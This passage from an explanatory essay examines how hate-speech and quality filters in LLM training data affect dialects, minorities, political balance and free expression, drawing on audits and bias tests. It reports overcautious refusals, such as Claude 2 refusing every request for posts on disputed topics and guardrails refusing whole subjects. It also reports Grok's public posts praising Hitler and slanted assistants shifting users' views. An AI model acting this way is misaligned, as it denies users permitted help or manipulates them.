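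| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ai2's classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter (Reddit links) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

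The word lists and two of the three classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same group. The third classifier, Perspective, showed almost no difference between them. But harm filters remove so little that they hardly change the balance. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before C4's word list was applied and 21.2% after. The quality filter based on Reddit links raised their share to 24.7%. Women were scarce in the data mainly because web pages mention famous men far more often.

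Pornography explains part of the gap. The most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered data. The study also provides little evidence about people who aren't famous enough to have a Wikidata entry.

Stranisci and colleagues' audit of filters and guardrails also covers ordinary mentions of gender and regional origin. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

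| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase | Word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| C4's list | Word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Ai2's classifier | Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so C4's list would not remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The figures don't even show that it flags such sentences more often than sentences about other groups. For example, the filters might flag 10 out of 1,000 sentences about one group, 8 of them because of the word list, and 20 out of 1,000 about another group, 10 of them because of the word list. In a table like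 this one, the list's rate would be 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it had flagged more sentences about the second.

The guardrail figures have a similar weakness, because the guardrails tended to flag the same sentences as C4's list. The audit does show that when a filter flags a sentence about a transgender person, it is usually because the sentence contains a word on that list, and that a guardrail will often flag the sentence too. Filters can therefore remove text about a subject before training, and guardrails can lead the chatbot to refuse the same subject afterwards.

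The result for Central America is the most extreme. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7%, Llama Guard 95.9% and MD-Judge 65.9%, while Ai2's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Llama Guard flagged 26.2% of the sentences that mentioned all other regions combined, and 6.5% of those that mentioned Western Europe.

Stranisci and colleagues see this as evidence that filters erase marginalised groups. But C4's list mostly matches sexual words, and nearly all of these sentences must have contained a listed word, so most of them may have come from pornographic pages. Much of the text may also have been copied from page to page. An ordinary article about Guatemala's economy would probably pass the filter.

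The two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that praised a film's "blonde baby dyke" and "African-American drag queen" as its most compelling characters. The students would have kept 37 sentences because the text represented a group, and 16 because someone was describing their own experience. They gave hate speech or discrimination as a reason for removal in 14 cases.

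The 88.5% comes from a sample weighted towards disputed sentences and reflects the opinions of only two people. They judged single sentences, which is realistic for Ai2's sentence-by-sentence filter, but many filters keep or discard whole documents. The real losses could therefore be larger under C4's rule, and smaller with a classifier that passes a whole page despite one bad sentence.

### Removal for low quality

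Filters that don't target hate speech can also favour some people's writing. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

Each of these effects was small. Doubling the value of local homes or raising the share of adults with degrees by 17 percentage points increased a school's average score by about one percentage point. Together, the characteristics the researchers measured explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

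Subject and style had a much larger effect on the filter's scores. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores and tended to score prize-winning plays and poetry below other kinds of writing. It mostly selected text that looked like journalism, which puts people who write informally at a disadvantage.

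*SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset of queer slang, suggests that filtering affects what models learn. It compares the scores that Dolma's filters gave to slang terms with how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted them. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and rare terms may both get low quality scores and be hard to learn. But a developer who fixed only the hate-speech filter could miss the main cause of the model's poor predictions.

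### The effect on chatbots

A model that has seen little of a dialect, or has learned to avoid it, will work badly for people who speak it. Xu and colleagues tested this using four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic. The method closest to filtering trained the model further on harmless comments. The others used a classifier or a second model to control what GPT-2 wrote.

Researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One detoxification method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on harmless tweets in African American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. When the researchers gave the models the first half of a tweet to complete, human raters judged the continuations worse and more likely to change the subject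 if the tweet was in African American English.

Replacing a pretraining filter with post-training or output checks doesn't avoid the problem, because developers train those systems on similar labels. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's Zo, a chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Would better classifiers or labels fix this?

Defenders of filtering can reply that these are engineering faults, and much of the evidence supports that reply. The worst figures come from a word list, and in the audit neither toxicity classifier flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Better instructions also made raters less likely to call harmless tweets offensive.

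Researchers have also tried to remove the bias after labelling. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes using GPT-3 to convert tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, so that researchers can correct labels that depended on dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposes training a classifier to detect abuse while reducing its reliance on signs of dialect.

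Neither relabelling nor retraining fully solves the problem. The survey warns that telling raters about an author's race can reinforce their prejudices instead of countering them. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black statements toxic, so a poor choice of raters leads to both wrongful removals and missed abuse. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* points out that even with perfect labels, a classifier can learn to associate a dialect with abuse if the two often occur together in its examples.

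Sabadin and colleagues tested how far newer systems have solved the problem. They used short test sentences in 11 languages, written or checked by native speakers. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table shows the share of harmless sentences each system flagged and the share of hateful ones it missed.

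| System | English, harmless flagged | English, hate missed | Arabic, harmless flagged | Arabic, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

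In English, the larger Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about half as many harmless sentences as the word list and missed far less hate speech, so better technology helps. It still flagged a quarter of the harmless sentences, but these were unusually hard cases, and the rate on ordinary text would be much lower.

A system can make few errors of one kind and many of the other, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured how reliably each one ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic, both larger models scored 0.59, hardly better than the small one's 0.55, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages was wider for the larger models. Native speakers, on a comparable measure, scored 0.99 in English and 0.86 in Arabic.

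All three researchers have ties to a company that sells a different approach to moderation, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing systems. Developers built the three guard models to check requests to chatbots, not to find hate speech in training data. None of the systems had more than 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models would probably do much better, though developers could afford to use them only to train cheaper classifiers.

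Even a perfect classifier would not remove text about every group equally. If pages that mention Muslims are hateful more often than pages that mention other groups, it would remove a larger share of them. That might be the right decision, but the developer would then need to add other text about Muslims to keep the same amount in the training data.

### Does filtering protect minorities?

Filtering can protect people from abuse and still leave them with a worse chatbot. The harms and benefits may also differ within a group. Black users who write in mainstream English and those who write in African American English benefit equally from a chatbot that produces fewer slurs. But if it understands dialect poorly, those who write in African American English may have to rephrase their questions, while those who write in mainstream English lose little.

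A chatbot has to understand its users' dialects even if it answers only in mainstream English, and it learns to do so from training data. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred answers in mainstream English, but that preference doesn't remove the need for other dialects in the training data.

Removing the filters would add little African American English to the training data. According to Deas and colleagues, documents in the dialect make up 0.07% of C4 and would make up only 0.11% if Google had not used the word list. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, and recommend involving speakers of the dialect in choosing sources. They also warn that collecting more of people's writing without their consent could expose private information.

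The claim that filtering protects minorities is therefore weakest for word lists. It is more plausible for a classifier that a developer has tested separately on each dialect and group, counting both the harmless text it removes and the hate it misses. Both counts are necessary because a less sensitive filter removes less harmless text in a dialect but also lets through more abuse of its speakers. Such tests are rare, and in their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier call Ai2's work on Dolma a notable exception because Ai2 had checked its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

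## Can a training set be politically neutral?

Testing a classifier on each dialect and group shows where its output differs from human labels, but not whether those labels are right. That depends on what the developer wants to remove. Anyone who builds a filter has to decide this, and people with different politics could reasonably decide it differently.

### Where a filter needs a value judgement

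The first decision is what counts as hate. A filter that protects political affiliation, for example, would remove a lot of everyday abuse between rival parties' voters that a filter limited to race, religion and sex would leave in.

Ziems and colleagues point out that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often chooses the values that annotators apply when they label examples. Hiring annotators with a mix of political views therefore helps only as far as their instructions leave them room to disagree.

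The threshold depends on how bad the developer thinks each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a classifier's score *p* is an accurate probability that a text is hateful, that keeping a hateful text does harm *H*, and that losing a harmless one does harm *L*. Removing the text does less expected harm than keeping it if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

A developer who thinks that keeping a hateful text is four times as bad as losing a harmless one should remove everything the classifier scores above 0.2, while one who thinks the reverse should remove only what scores above 0.8. They could agree on how accurate the classifier is and still disagree about the threshold.

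Choosing which sources count as good can also affect a model's politics. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found that the early BERT family of models gave more socially conservative answers than OpenAI's GPT models. They suggest this may be because books played a significant role in training early models, while later ones relied mainly on web text, which tends to be more liberal than older books. Post-training may also have contributed to the difference in the newer GPT models.

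Finally, a developer who removes misinformation or balances opinions has to decide which claims are still open to debate. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots questions about principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that they thought deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time, as if the matter were controversial. Fisher and colleagues also warn that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so including equal amounts from each might require a developer to use less reliable text.

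### One sentence under two definitions

The Common Crawl sentence that accused the Democrats of using asylum as a cover for bringing in foreigners shows how much the definition matters. Here are two definitions that a sensible developer might write:

- **Narrow:** hate speech insults or dehumanises people because of a trait such as race, religion or nationality, or calls for violence or discrimination against them.
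- **Broad:** hate speech also includes text that portrays such a group as a threat or as part of a plot.

Under the narrow definition, the developer keeps the sentence. It accuses a party of dishonesty and makes no claim about what foreigners are like. Voters often argue about the motives behind immigration policy.

Under the broad definition, the developer removes it because it presents immigration as a scheme to win elections. A defender of this definition could point out that several mass murderers have justified their attacks with theories about a plot to replace white people with immigrants, and that these theories often contain no insults.

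A sentence from the other side, "Republicans only restrict immigration because they are afraid of non-white voters," also attributes a dishonest motive to a party, but a filter using either definition would keep it because it doesn't portray any protected group as a threat. Filtering with the broad definition would therefore probably remove more text from one side of the immigration debate, even though the definition doesn't mention parties or policies. That doesn't make it a bad definition, but a developer who adopts it should expect complaints of political bias and can't answer them just by saying that the rule is the same for everyone.

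### How much left-leaning and right-leaning text there is

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political slant of data used to train three families of open models. They drew random samples from four pretraining datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and added two of the datasets Ai2 used to post-train Olmo 3. After removing non-English text, they had about 1.4 million documents.

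Two open language models then classified each document as left, right or neutral. The researchers told the models to consider partisan vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax"), the policies a text supported, and what it emphasised or left out. "Neutral" included everything without a clear slant, from recipes to balanced news reports.

| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
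|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Every dataset contained more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and the post-training data was the most one-sided. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents often covered the same topics, such as the federal government and relations with China. But minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing were more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws and Christianity were more typical of right-leaning ones.

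The exact ratios are uncertain. In a test on news articles that people had labelled, the method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. It also wrongly labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. It must have made this mistake much less often on the training data, where it labelled only about 2% to 6% of documents as left or right, but even a few errors among so many neutral documents could shift the ratios.

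It's also unclear what the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents should be. A developer could aim for equal numbers, the proportions among American voters, or the proportions among everyone who uses the chatbot, and each would give a different "neutral" dataset. The instructions defined left and right by the positions of the two main US parties, so an article in favour of public health insurance would probably count as left-leaning, although conservative parties in much of Europe support it too.

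These figures give little reason to think filtering caused the slant. Ceron and colleagues describe The Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four pretraining datasets, and those two had the highest ratios. But the datasets draw on different sources, and the researchers did not measure an unfiltered crawl, which would have been a better comparison.

### Do models pick up the slant?

Ceron and colleagues next compared the data with the models' answers on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they had a language model label documents as supporting or opposing a policy and calculated

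stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones would give 0.5. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers each time, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the training data, with an average *r* of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. For Olmo 3, the correlation with its main pretraining dataset was 0.92 before any post-training. Only Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

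The researchers call these correlations "associative rather than causal", and each is based on only eight points, one per issue. The pretraining datasets were also so similar (their stances had an average correlation of 0.96) that Olmo's answers would probably match Falcon's training data almost as well as Olmo's own. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model took its views from its particular dataset. A developer also can't use it to predict what would happen if half of the left-leaning documents were missing, because a correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are.

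Finding out requires changing the data, which Feng and colleagues did in 2023 with two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, removed hateful posts with a classifier, and trained each model further on each of the six collections. They then scored the models on the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives separate scores for social and economic views, each from −10 to 10.

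Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift highlighted in the paper was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (fairly conservative) to −3.03 (fairly liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.6 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.6. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to an extreme.

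So training data affects a model's political answers, at least in small models and on a test that critics consider vague and biased towards libertarian answers. The experiment also confirms that a hate-speech filter doesn't prevent political slant, because the researchers had applied one to all six collections.

Feng and colleagues then turned four of the partisan RoBERTa models into hate-speech detectors, training each on the same labelled examples. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but the two left-leaning detectors were one or two percentage points better at recognising hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people. The detector trained on right-leaning news was about two points better than the others at recognising hate against Christians. A developer who built a filter on any of these models would give it a slight political preference without choosing to. Combining the partisan models raised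 balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) to 90.2%, from 88.8% for the best single model.

### Is it neutral to leave the data alone?

Some people conclude that a developer should not filter for hate or politics, so that the model learns from what people actually wrote and the developer favours no one.

This argument uses one of several meanings of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes three that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished. For a filter, neutrality of procedure roughly means applying the same impartial rule to everyone, neutrality of aim not intending to help either side, and neutrality of effect leaving neither side better off. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible.

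Neutral procedure, neutral aims and political balance can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a dataset contains 100 articles for looser immigration rules and 100 for stricter ones, and an impartial rule against dehumanising language removes 5 of the first group and 20 of the second. The procedure and the aim are neutral, but the balance is now 95 to 80. To restore it, the developer must treat the two sides differently, by tolerating more dehumanising language from one, removing acceptable articles from the other, or looking for more articles in favour of stricter rules.

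Leaving the data unfiltered avoids this problem but still has political effects. Web text is not a fair sample of opinion, and propagandists can flood the web with their material, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Developers who don't filter for hate still remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages, so no large model learns from the web exactly as it is.

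Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that neutrality is impossible in principle. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, moderate views are political positions too, and even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. It would be a mistake to infer that all choices are equally partisan. A developer who removes spam may shift the balance of opinion slightly, whereas one who removes every article in favour of gun control does so on purpose and by a lot. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it:

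| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Unhelpful, and biased if it refuses one side more |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts instead | The choice of facts can imply an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still persuade people |
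| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever asks | It can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's politics | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different slants | Users need to know the slants |

None of these approaches requires a balanced training set. Most concern how the chatbot responds to a question, which a developer can test and correct much more easily than the proportions of opinion in trillions of words. The last approach even allows each developer to be partisan, provided that others are partisan in different ways. Fisher and colleagues thought that the market did not yet have this variety, because most models leaned liberal.

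### Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's training data

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan that would have added to that diversity. He wrote on X that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He also asked users to suggest "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant politically incorrect but true claims.

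Musk, who had long complained that other chatbots were "woke", presented the plan as a way to remove falsehoods. It was also curation on a much larger scale than any hate-speech filter, with roughly the opposite political aim. A person or model would have to decide what counted as an error, which on contested subjects is the same problem as deciding what counts as hate. Using Grok to decide would not solve it, because Grok's judgement comes from the data that Musk considered unreliable and from xAI's own post-training.

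Rewriting can also hide more than deletion does. A model may still learn a deleted article's argument from similar articles, but if the developer rewrites all of them, the model learns a corrected version and may attribute it to people who never held that view. The same objection applies to the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*. The two projects use similar methods, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other must be judging the content or how much text each would change.

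### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

The large American laboratories mostly discuss political bias as a problem of how a chatbot answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

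GPT-4o and o3 had bias scores of up to 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, caused the most bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed any sign of political bias, but this is partly because people rarely ask it about politics. The share of political answers that are biased would be a more useful figure.

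Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores were:

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
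| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Research by Andrew Hall and two colleagues, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, supports this. Users perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. GPT-5's lower score may therefore be a poor measure of ChatGPT as people use it.

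Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they share a bias. The two models also sometimes interpreted the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

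Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published these results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", but Anthropic has tested its models for political bias since February 2025. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as earlier models on bias and integrity, according to Anthropic.

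Both companies describe changing the model's behaviour, not its pretraining data. Anthropic uses the system prompt and post-training that rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could tell whether it is liberal or conservative. OpenAI uses its test to find specific faults and correct them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 does say the company filtered the training data by "deduplication and classification", but its description of the data doesn't specify what the classifiers looked for.

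High scores on Anthropic's tests are compatible with what Ceron and colleagues found. Anthropic checked whether a model helps both sides equally well, while Ceron and colleagues made models agree or disagree with political statements. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against rent control and still favour it when forced to choose.

The training data still limits what post-training can achieve. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. To do that, a model must be trained on text written by people who hold those views, including some text that a broad hate-speech filter would remove.

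## Does filtering restrict free expression?

A chatbot can explain a view fairly only if it has learned enough about it, so a filter that removes a view affects what users can find out. Filtering barely restricts writers, who can still publish whatever a developer leaves out. Free expression also protects readers. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that 173 countries have ratified, covers the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information and ideas. The serious objections to filtering concern users' freedom to seek and receive them.

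### Mill's argument for hearing bad opinions

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against suppressing unpopular opinions. Such an opinion may be true, and people who suppress it assume they can't be wrong. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people benefit from hearing it, because those who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

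Mill wanted people to hear an opinion from someone who believed it and would defend it in earnest, not just from an opponent summarizing it. He also feared social pressure as much as the law, so he wouldn't have been reassured that companies, rather than governments, do the filtering.

If a developer removes every text arguing that immigrants from certain countries can't integrate but keeps the rebuttals, the model learns the view from its opponents. A student who asks for the best case for that view will get the version its opponents found easiest to answer, and may be unprepared to meet someone who argues it better.

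Chatbots have given lopsided answers on controversial topics. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, asked the chatbot Pi why some people think transgender women should not compete in women's professional tournaments. Pi used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to argue against them. Post-training or a system prompt could easily have caused this. But if filtering the training data had caused it, the developer couldn't have fixed it just by changing the system prompt.

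Mill was writing about suppressing opinions, though, and a filter leaves the original texts where they were. The student can search for them, and a chatbot with web search can read them while it answers. This works well for people who look further, but less well for those who accept the chatbot's first answer or don't know there is a better argument to look for.

Mill's argument is also only about opinions, and a lot of what filters remove is pornography or plain abuse, which gives no reasons for believing anything. Mill accepted some limits on expressing opinions too. He wrote that a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

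The hard case is an essay that calmly argues that one race should lose the vote. Waldron's account of hate speech provides a reason to remove it, since it denies people's equal standing. But the essay also states an opinion and gives reasons for it, which is a reason to keep it under Mill's argument. A developer can partly avoid the choice by keeping such essays in the training data, perhaps with a label, and using post-training to stop the model from endorsing them.

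### A few companies, many users

A publisher who rejects a manuscript does little harm if the writer can try many others. There are far fewer major chatbots, and each has a very large audience. ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argued in 2024 that ordinary users had few alternatives, because every major free chatbot they examined had restrictive speech policies.

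A slanted chatbot can also change what its users think. *Speech in the Machine*, a 2023 paper from PEN America, an organisation that defends writers, describes an experiment with a writing assistant that was biased for or against social media. People who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without help, and significantly more likely to say they shared its opinion. The bias was deliberate, so the experiment can't show how much a hate-speech filter would influence users.

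Developers can answer that choosing what to teach a model is itself expression. An encyclopedia editor decides which subjects deserve an article, and a rule forcing a developer to include neo-Nazi forums would override a similar judgement. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept that companies have their own freedom of expression. This supports only a developer's right to choose, however, and readers benefit from editors' freedom mainly because different editors make different choices. They would benefit much less if every chatbot company made the same ones.

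Companies differ in what their chatbots refuse. For *That Violates My Policies*, The Future of Free Speech (2025) gave eight models the same controversial requests, and the share they accepted ranged from 53% to 100%. Whether their training data differs is much harder to tell. The report's executive summary describes the data as "unlikely to vary significantly" between the models. If that is right, a user who switches chatbots will get different refusals, but material left out of one model's training data will also be missing from the others'.

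But the report also found that none of the eight companies disclosed its training data, so this is a guess. The toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared flagged largely different sentences, so developers who use different classifiers probably leave different gaps.

Open models give people another way around filtering. Three of the eight models had public weights, and anyone with the skill can train such a model further on text that its developer removed. PEN America also describes volunteers who built "uncensored" chatbots. A co-founder of one, Open Assistant, thought that social media platforms should police AI-generated text, since people are likely to spread it there. These options are most useful to people who know that something is missing and care enough to look for it.

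### Removals that nobody can appeal

A user whose request is refused knows about it and can complain. According to The Future of Free Speech, several companies explain their refusals, and several let users appeal account suspensions. Developers usually offer nothing comparable when they filter training data. They don't notify a page's author that it was removed, and readers can't see what is missing. PEN America similarly considers the effects of censorship by omission less visible than those of disinformation or online abuse.

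But a right to appeal the removal of individual pages would achieve very little. Developers discard billions of web documents, and restoring any one of them would not noticeably change the model. Filtering matters when it removes most of the writing about a subject or from a point of view, which outsiders could check if they had the filter's rules and a sample of what it removed. The objection is therefore a good reason to be open about filtering, more than a reason to stop it.

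Refusals can also restrict users more than filtering does. Suppose someone wants help with a Facebook post in favour of banning abortion. A model trained without the most abusive 5% of web pages could still write it, because its training data would include thousands of civil articles on the subject. A chatbot trained to avoid controversy would refuse, even if its training data had not been filtered. In Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's test, Anthropic's Claude 2 refused all 18 requests for Facebook posts on disputed subjects.

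Filtering is more worrying to someone mainly concerned about slow, unnoticed changes in what people believe. Nobody has measured whether filtering causes such changes, and doing so would be difficult while companies keep their datasets secret.

### Can a model answer hate that it has never read?

Strict filtering makes models worse at detecting hate speech, and people need chatbots to explain it as well as detect it. A mother may ask why her son finds an antisemitic forum persuasive, what its slang means, and what she could say to him. A model trained only on clean text might recommend tolerance but be unable to explain the forum's jokes, grievances or code words.

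A good filter would leave plenty of useful material, because web pages that discuss hate far outnumber those that promote it. Histories, court reports and interviews with former members can explain why people join extremist movements. During post-training, developers can also teach a model to argue against hateful claims, as the Cambridge researcher did with example replies.

This objection applies mostly to crude filters, which remove discussion of hate speech along with the hate speech itself. Even an accurate filter would have one drawback, because new slang probably appears on hateful forums well before anyone explains it elsewhere. A developer building a model for moderators therefore has good reason to keep some of that text.

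### What human-rights standards ask

PEN America wants human rights, particularly free expression, to be central to AI policy. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, turns this principle into specific tests taken from the treaty that also contains the right to seek and receive information.

Article 19 of the treaty allows restrictions on expression if they pass three tests. *Legality* requires a public rule clear enough for people to know what it prohibits. *Legitimacy* requires that the restriction protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. *Necessity* requires that the restriction be the least intrusive measure that works and proportionate to its aim. Article 20(2) prohibits advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

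These rules bind governments, not companies. But the UN's guiding principles on business expect companies to respect human rights, and Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed to international human-rights standards.

Most hate-speech filters would be hard to defend under the legality test, because their developers don't publish the categories or thresholds. Many would also be hard to defend as necessary. A former UN expert on free expression asked companies to look for tools that don't interfere with speech, choose the least intrusive one, and show that it works. In experiments, output checks reduced toxic text more than strict filters did, so a developer would have to explain why it needed the strict filter as well. But a filter stops nobody from speaking, so it is arguably less intrusive than a refusal.

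The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document, gives six factors for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime. An automatic filter can assess very few of them.

| Factor | What a court would consider | What a filter can usually judge |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Tensions in the society at the time | Almost nothing |
| Speaker | The person's standing and influence | Very little |
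| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite people | Something, from the wording |
| Content and form | What the speech says and how | Quite a lot |
| Extent | How widely it spread | Almost nothing |
| Likelihood of harm | Whether harm was probable and imminent | Very little |

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama apply the factors to chatbots' answers. They think an answer is less dangerous than a social media post because normally only the person who asked for it sees it. They conclude that most limits on hate speech belong on the platforms where people publish. This is reasonable for private conversations, but it would not cover Grok's posts praising Hitler, which were public from the start.

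A text in a training set is even further from any audience. Developers can still remove text that isn't criminal, because the Rabat factors set a threshold for punishing someone, which filtering doesn't do. A developer who removed only criminal incitement would leave in most of the text that people want filtered.

The standards are more useful as a warning that vague rules can expand. In earlier research on eight social media platforms, The Future of Free Speech found that their hate-speech policies protected an average of fewer than five characteristics in 2011 and 12 by 2020. Developers may never have to announce that they have added a category to a filter.

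### Tests of what chatbots refuse

The Future of Free Speech has studied chatbots' policies and answers, but not their training data, so its results provide evidence about refusals but little about filtering.

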